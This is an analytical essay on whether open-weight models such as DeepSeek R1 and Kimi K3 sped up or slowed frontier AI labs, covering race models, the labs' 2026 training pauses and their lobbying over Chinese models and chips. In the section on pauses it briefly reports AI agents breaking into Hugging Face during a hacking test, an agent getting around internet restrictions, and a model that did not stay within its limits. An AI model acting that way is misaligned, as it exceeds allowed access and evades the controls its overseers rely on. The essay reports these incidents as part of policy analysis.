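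A release could also slow this race if it made an early lead less valuable, for example by making it easy for customers to switch to a later model. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning cuts the share of computing power spent on research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of a head start so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into research. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common pace would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the period of fastest development were shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start would produce that split in computing power.

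Secrecy would also make Gan's ideal hard to approach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. Gan concludes that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. If a laggard publishes its weights, everyone can see what it has finished, but the leader's unreleased models stay hidden.

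## Did the leaders speed up or slow down?

Open models have not clearly made the leading developers speed up or slow down. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI promised to bring some launches forward, but it isn't known to have done so. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the leaders launched many new models and paused some of their training. They attributed the pauses to safety and security problems, not to competition from free models.

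The best evidence of a change of pace would be a company launching a model earlier than it had announced. Other evidence would include shorter gaps between models, faster progress at the frontier, safety steps that a company cut or added, and the reasons it gave at the time. Capital spending is less useful because companies also build data centres to serve existing customers.

### OpenAI's promise after R1

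DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. A week later, Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI "will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that he also said OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research roadmap. So he was promising to bring some releases forward without changing OpenAI's plans.

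OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days after that message, but it had planned the release before R1 came out. It had shown the model in December and aimed to release it around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks.

BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman's promise concerned the full-size o3, which OpenAI had also shown in December. If anything, that model came late. OpenAI had said o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, but decided in February not to launch it separately. It changed its mind in April and released o3 on 16 April, 11 weeks after o3-mini. OpenAI may have hurried its research tool, Deep Research, released on 2 February, or GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, but outsiders can't tell because it had not previously published a release date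 for either.

There is better evidence that OpenAI changed who could use its models. Three days after R1's release, Altman announced that people with free ChatGPT accounts would get o3-mini. Only paying customers could use OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Giving free users access was a natural response to DeepSeek's popular free app, and it would have made as much sense if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private.

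Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought people were overreacting to R1. In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that the cost of producing a model of a given quality had already been falling about fourfold each year, and that R1 fitted this trend. He thought the new development was that DeepSeek might have joined the handful of companies able to train leading models. He expected several companies, probably including DeepSeek, to spend much more on stronger models. But he said this rise in spending was already under way, so his remarks don't show that R1 caused it.

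### What the leaders released after Kimi K3

The months after Kimi K3 were busier:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers at first |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
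| October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned but shelved |
| By early December | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The dates not given earlier come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

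Anthropic replaced Opus 5 after 60 days, and the leaders launched five models in September. However, a large model takes months to train and test, so most of these models were probably well under way before K3 appeared in July. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Fable 5.1 and Astra two days apart, which looks more like a race between those two companies than a response to a Chinese model released seven weeks earlier.

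Neither company is known to have said that it moved a launch because of K3. Their public statements about open models that summer concerned safety and regulation. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, they worried about intense competition as AI did more of the work of AI research. They might have counted open rivals as part of that competition, but the leaders were also competing intensely with each other.

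The leaders did make their models harder for followers to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that this had cut the data such customers obtained by 90% to 99%. If the defences work, they lengthen the leaders' lead without requiring faster releases. But the article points out that customers can still see much of what a model does when it writes and tests software, which is also where Chinese developers seem to have copied most.

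### Why a steady trend settles little

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best combined test score on its Capabilities Index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. R1 came out nine months later, so it can't have started the faster trend.

There is also no obvious second jump after R1. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Neither rate is far from 15 points a year, though both depend heavily on which models one compares.

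A moderate response to K3 would probably not show up in the index. If K3 led the leaders to speed up progress from 15 points a year to 18, the best score would rise by 6 points in four months instead of 5. That one-point difference is too small to notice when a single new model can raise the record by several points and Epoch AI's figure for o1 has changed by 0.4 points between editions. Also, few models trained after K3 had appeared by the end of the year.

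Even several years of steady progress would be hard to interpret. Each further gain takes much more computing than the last, so progress might have slowed without open rivals. In that case, R1 would have sped the leaders up even though the index kept rising at the same rate. Smaller expected profits could also slow the leaders while closer competition speeds them up, and the two effects could cancel out. The index covers only models that the public can test, so a laboratory could be moving faster in private.

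### Would free models leave nobody to pay?

The most direct argument that free models would slow the frontier came from Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who had joined OpenAI in July 2026 as head of strategic futures. Later that month, days after the release of K3, he argued that the top companies must raise billions of dollars for computing to keep improving their systems. If everyone used models that people mostly don't pay for, he said, there would be no way to finance further frontier development.

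Ball did not necessarily expect development to stop. Mint quotes him as saying that a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism", with governments providing AI as public infrastructure. Governments would then fund development in place of companies, and they might race just as hard. Ball and OpenAI both said he wasn't speaking for the company, and he later clarified that he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI.

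One part of the argument looks sound. If free models took most of the American leaders' revenue, the companies giving those models away could not replace the lost research spending out of their own sales. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

But investors were still willing to fund Anthropic. Although technology shares fell in July, the company raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the most ever raised in a stock market debut (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). It had spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, so the proceeds alone could pay for more than two years of computing at that rate.

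Anthropic might have raised more without open rivals. It raised $81 billion by selling about 5.4% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the $2 trillion that shareholders were discussing in August, the same stake would have brought in $108 billion. Open models can explain at most part of the $27 billion difference, since Anthropic's growth had also slowed for other reasons. With $81 billion to spend, Anthropic is unlikely to have cut back its research for lack of another $27 billion.

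### A promise that came to depend on the lead

The shorter a company's lead, the less time it has to stop and fix problems. Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

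Open models probably had little to do with the change. Anthropic made it five months before K3, and the exception applies to competitors of any kind. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic and the best open model is four months behind, the open model makes no difference to whether Anthropic has a significant lead. It would matter only if Anthropic got well ahead of its closed rivals while an open developer kept up.

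### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later that year, in spite of the competition. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. KTVU lists further incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The two companies then held back several kinds of work:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
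|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this training | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Alignment and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
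| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard for alignment and security |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the September ones from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

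Amodei announced the latest delay on 30 November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Pretraining was still on hold in early December.

Delaying one stage of training doesn't necessarily slow a company much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that one such delay at Anthropic would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.

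Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research. Lifland expects this wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. These are midpoints of very wide ranges.

The pauses also didn't stop the companies from selling new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol within days of announcing its broadest pause. However, it gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, even though strong free models were available. Astra did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set.

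### What Amodei says about followers

Amodei has written more about this trade-off than any other leader of a major laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing improvements in AI so that safety work could catch up. His main worries were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he wanted companies to slow down together so that none would lose its commercial advantage.

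He saw China's progress as the limit on slowing down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, summarises his view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them and endanger national security. China's best models are mostly open, but this argument doesn't depend on that. A Chinese laboratory that kept its models secret would limit an American slowdown just as much if it were equally close behind.

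He therefore wanted to restrict China's access to chips and to American models' outputs while the United States slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that the essay would have America slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares this plan to an outcome in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips.

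In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that a leading company "also accelerates the field". He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first, but he is less worried about smaller steps. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

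Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that he called for a slower race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Slowing everyone down could help preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a fair reason to doubt his proposals for other companies, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own next model.

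### Did close rivals make the pauses shorter or harder?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. By Raschka's narrower count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models in early December, and six weeks is nearly half of that gap. So a free model could plausibly make a company hesitate over a delay of this length, but another American company would overtake it sooner.

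It also matters whether the followers keep advancing when the leader stops. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories train on American models' answers (distillation), use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training materials more cheaply a few months later. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

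Suppose an American leader that is seven months ahead makes no progress for six weeks. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls to five and a half months. If half of their progress depends on new American models and that half stops too, the lead falls only to six and a quarter months. They could keep learning from existing models for a while, though, so the short-term loss would be closer to the full six weeks. ChinaTalk concludes from calculations like this that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. It acknowledges that the estimates of how much China gains from copying rest on little evidence.

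mtslive, in *America First*, had noticed a related tension in August, soon after Moonshot released K3's weights. Some of the people who said that China would overtake a slower America also said that Chinese progress came from copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing the American models alone might slow both countries.

There is no sign that a free model cut short any particular pause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had another incident 23 days later, so the first pause may have been too brief. But OpenAI launched Astra six days after the restart, in the same week as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so pressure from Anthropic would explain any hurry at least as well as pressure from Moonshot.

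Close rivals have been a more obvious obstacle to longer pauses that need government support. Kumari reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down because he did not want America to lose its lead over China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, as saying that "every month counts" when the lead is only six to nine months. On the Chinese side, Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

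Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the leaders can take precautions lasting weeks or months on their own, but longer ones would probably need China's agreement.

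## Did the leaders turn to government instead?

OpenAI and Anthropic asked the American government to act against Chinese competitors in 2025 and 2026, while continuing to launch new models. They got part of what they asked for when the government tightened its controls on chips in November 2026, but it is not known to have imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by early December. Many of the measures under discussion could have protected both national security and the leaders' profits, so it is hard to tell which the companies cared about more.

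### How a rule can protect a margin

A leader can protect its prices by persuading a government to ban a rival's free model. Limits on chips or distillation don't affect models that already exist, but they can delay the next free one or make it more expensive to develop. Compulsory safety tests can also favour closed developers, who can monitor their customers and block dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so its developer may find it harder to pass the same tests.

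In the earlier example, a free model limited the leader's margin on routine work to $2.20 per million tokens. Suppose a ban removes that model and leaves a weaker American one at the same price of $1.20. If the leader's model is worth $5 more than the American one, the leader can charge $6.20, and its margin rises to $4.20.

Delaying free models can be worth even more to the leader. When the leader launched a better model every eight months and a free equivalent arrived four months later, the leader's average margin was $9.22. If chip limits stretched the lag to six months, the average would rise to $11.11. If the lag exceeded eight months, no free model would match the leader's newest one before the leader replaced it, and the margin would return to $13. So chip limits could protect a leader's profits without making it illegal to use any model.

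### Two responses to DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China. He thought DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that developers would put any savings from cheaper training into smarter models, so they would still need more chips. He expected that AI better than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while.

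This argument is about military and political power, and it would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its models secret. Amodei had also called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, before R1 came out. In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he gave another reason for wanting a lead, accepting that China could jump ahead if American safety laws slowed American developers. But chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei denied that the controls were a way of avoiding competition.

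OpenAI mixed security and commerce more openly. In March 2025, it sent the White House its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan (OpenAI 2025). OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", although DeepSeek's best-known funding was private. It also warned that the Chinese government could demand users' data or make DeepSeek manipulate its models. Running the model outside DeepSeek's own service removes the worry about data but not the one about manipulation.

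OODA Loop's *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* says the submission recommended that the government consider banning Chinese models. OpenAI's wording was narrower. The company listed security rules that could apply to data centres in friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It also called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and said the country needed both.

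The Internet Governance Project (2025) accused OpenAI of presenting protectionism as a defence of democracy. The submission partly supports this charge, because OpenAI asked American diplomats to "maximally expand" the market share of what it called democratic AI. But not all of its requests responded to free models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI used DeepSeek to justify policies it already wanted, such as the right to train models on copyrighted work.

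### When does distillation become theft?

The leaders complained more specifically about Chinese developers' use of American models' outputs. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1.

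Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. Google and xAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies, as Mahmood told the same House committee in written testimony in April.

Distillation is also a normal way to make smaller, cheaper models, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories do it with their own. It complains that the Chinese companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service. Critics reply that Anthropic has little standing to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

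Stopping distillation would help the leaders' profits, because a company that copies their results can offer a substitute without paying for all of the research. It could also help security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April memo that foreign companies could use distillation to strip out a model's safeguards, according to ASIS International. Distillation also lets Chinese developers do more with the chips they have.

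*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes Anthropic's own countermeasures, including software that detects suspicious use, stricter account checks and data-sharing with other laboratories. Anthropic was willing to lose about $250 million a month by cutting off users who broke its rules, but this doesn't show its motive, because the loss could protect either later profits or national security.

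### The fight over Kimi K3

Officials had considered acting against Chinese open models long before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. The White House considered making companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Security agencies discussed a public warning, and the Commerce Department drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that the measures would stifle innovation stopped all four.

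K3 revived these ideas in July 2026. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology this way. But Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation and open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Beijing threatened to retaliate against any penalties, according to Bloomberg's Shepard and Eastland.

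The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted "the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called this regulatory capture, in which companies use rules meant to benefit the public to protect themselves from competitors. Dean Ball had warned that free models could leave nobody to fund frontier development. Mint reports that Sacks read this as a confession of the strategy, though Ball said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national system for evaluating new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

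Some evidence supports Sacks's charge, though much of it comes from unnamed people. One source told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months, which leaves it unclear whether the laboratories made the proposals themselves. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role, while Anthropic declined to comment.

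The Information reports that the two companies also wanted the government to review models from competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Some of these competitors argued that reviews should focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

A leader could want equal treatment without wanting to handicap anyone. Suppose a review delays each of its launches by a month, while a free rival that is normally four months behind faces no review. The leader's head start shrinks to three months, and its average margin in the earlier example falls from $9.22 to about $8.28. Reviewing both would restore the four-month gap. OpenAI and Anthropic also discussed using a model's abilities to decide whether it needed a longer review, which fits a concern about security better than deciding by who made the model.

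### Who signed the open letter

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter on 24 July asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), presents open models as a source of competition, lower costs and control for customers. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but say that people defending against hackers need models as capable as those the hackers use. They also want the government to deal with unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general.

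None of the first 25 signatories sold a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). They included chip and server makers, software companies and investors, and the AI developers among them already published weights. Many had a financial reason to want cheap models. Open models could bring Nvidia new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which customers would welcome.

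So the letter's supporters were defending their own profits as much as Sacks said the closed laboratories were. AI models are a complement to what many of them sell. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

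OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared letting the government decide which models companies could offer. The company had recently needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies could sign and still lobby against distillation, because the letter allows legal action against unlawful copying. Signing is harder to reconcile with private lobbying against Chinese open models, if the New York Times is right.

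### What Amodei wanted instead of a ban

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement the company published on 27 July, Amodei said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. In his view, banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but do little for security, because terrorists and hostile governments would ignore the ban. He most feared that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI, which it could keep secret.

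He asked for stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences could take years.

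All three measures could also raise Anthropic's profits. The chip and distillation measures would slow the developers that push its prices down the most, and a strong open model might fail a test that Claude could pass. But Amodei's exemption would still let the cheapest models compete for routine work, such as translation, where free models cut a leader's margin the most.

His denial doesn't necessarily contradict the New York Times report, because a company can oppose a ban on all open models and still lobby for sanctions on particular Chinese developers. The public record doesn't show exactly what Anthropic asked for in private.

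Other people were proposing tests too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, whose voluntary reviews could later become binding. Senator Mark Warner called for compulsory testing. Warner sells no AI models, so support for tests isn't limited to companies that might profit from them.

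### What the government did

The White House considered many ways to restrict Chinese open models that summer. According to The Decoder's account of a later New York Times report, three of President Trump's senior officials, including Bessent, spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Just Security lists further proposals, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, disclosure rules and warning letters from financial regulators.

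After the technology industry objected, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Amazon began offering Kimi K3 on its cloud platform in September, and there was still no general ban by October. A ban would be hard to enforce. OODA Loop points out that a government can tax imported cars or exclude Huawei's equipment more easily than it can control software that people download and run themselves.

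The government did restrict some of its own purchases and use. In 2025, Congress limited the use of DeepSeek on federal and defence networks, citing security and privacy. Such limits protect government data without burdening other users, though they also reserve some customers for DeepSeek's competitors. Procurement rules and the threat of blacklisting can also discourage private companies. One source told Axios that this pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban.

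The largest new restriction was a rule on remote access to chips, which the Commerce Department announced on 15 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The department wanted to stop companies from renting chips in a third country to get around its limits on shipments of the same chips.

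The Commerce Department's 132-page rule adds restrictions on supplying chips to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence. The department did not ask for public comment before issuing the rule.

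The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It applies whether or not a company publishes its weights, and it leaves existing free models in place, so it fits the security argument Amodei had made since January 2025. If it puts Chinese companies further behind, it could also do more for the leaders' profits than many of the measures officials dropped. It will probably reduce Nvidia's sales.

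| Measure | How it could help the leaders' profits | How it could help security | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese open models | Removes cheap substitutes | Keeps manipulated models out of American companies | Not adopted by October 2026 |
| Limits on government use | Reserves some customers | Protects government data | In force for DeepSeek since 2025 |
| Sanctions for distillation | Make it riskier to copy the leaders | Slow Chinese developers | Threatened in July 2026 |
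| Compulsory safety tests | May delay or block strong open models | Find dangerous abilities before release | Under debate in July 2026 |
| Limits on remote access to chips | Delay the next free models | Slow Chinese military and civilian AI | Announced in November 2026 |

Government involvement could hurt the leaders too. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. In June, the administration placed export controls on the company's models after a dispute over a security flaw, and Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. These actions suggest that Anthropic had not captured its regulators.

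### Lobbying while racing

The leaders' schedules show little sign that they lobbied instead of building better models. Axios reported that when Sam Altman visited Washington at the end of July, he mainly discussed the abilities of OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, with the administration. He also discussed tools that would let the government slow AI development in an emergency. OpenAI began rolling out Astra five weeks later, and Anthropic launched three new models between late July and late September.

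The leaders had little reason to choose between lobbying and building better models. In the earlier hypothetical, open models cost Anthropic $1.3 billion of gross profit in one quarter. If lobbying had a 5% chance of preventing that loss, it would be worth $65 million a quarter, which would pay for many lobbyists but very little frontier training. But officials had dropped most of the earlier proposals, so lobbying was too uncertain to rely on, whereas a new model can win back customers as soon as it goes on sale.

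A lasting restriction could still weaken the pressure to race, because a leader can take longer over its next model if its nearest free competitor is a year behind. But other closed laboratories would still compete with it, and the November rule was too recent to have had much effect on launches by early December.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

Security concerns and commercial interest would lead a company to lobby for many of the same measures, so its support for a measure is weak evidence of its motive. Its position on harmless models is better evidence. A cheap model that translates documents can take a lot of business from a leader without helping anyone build a weapon. A company worried only about security would have no reason to restrict that model, but a company protecting its profits would. Amodei's proposed exemption is evidence for the security explanation. OpenAI's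 2025 proposal is more ambiguous because it concerned models' origin and privacy risks and had no exemption for weaker models.

It also matters whether a company supports rules that would cost it money. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, with public reports and penalties for violations. OpenAI endorsed a later version without these requirements. Anthropic's endorsement counts somewhat in its favour, although a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small competitor.

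Positions a company took before it had much to lose also deserve some weight. Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $1 billion a year when Amodei called for tighter chip controls in January 2025. But the company already hoped to earn far more, so his early support doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

Private documents would be better evidence, as they would be for the motives for releasing a model. Drafts that the companies gave to officials would show whether the companies wanted to restrict dangerous abilities or everything made in China, but none are public.

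American open models may provide another test. If Meta or Amazon publishes one that takes a lot of business from OpenAI and Anthropic but passes the same safety tests as those two companies' models, a company concerned about Chinese power or dangerous abilities would have no reason to ask for limits on it.
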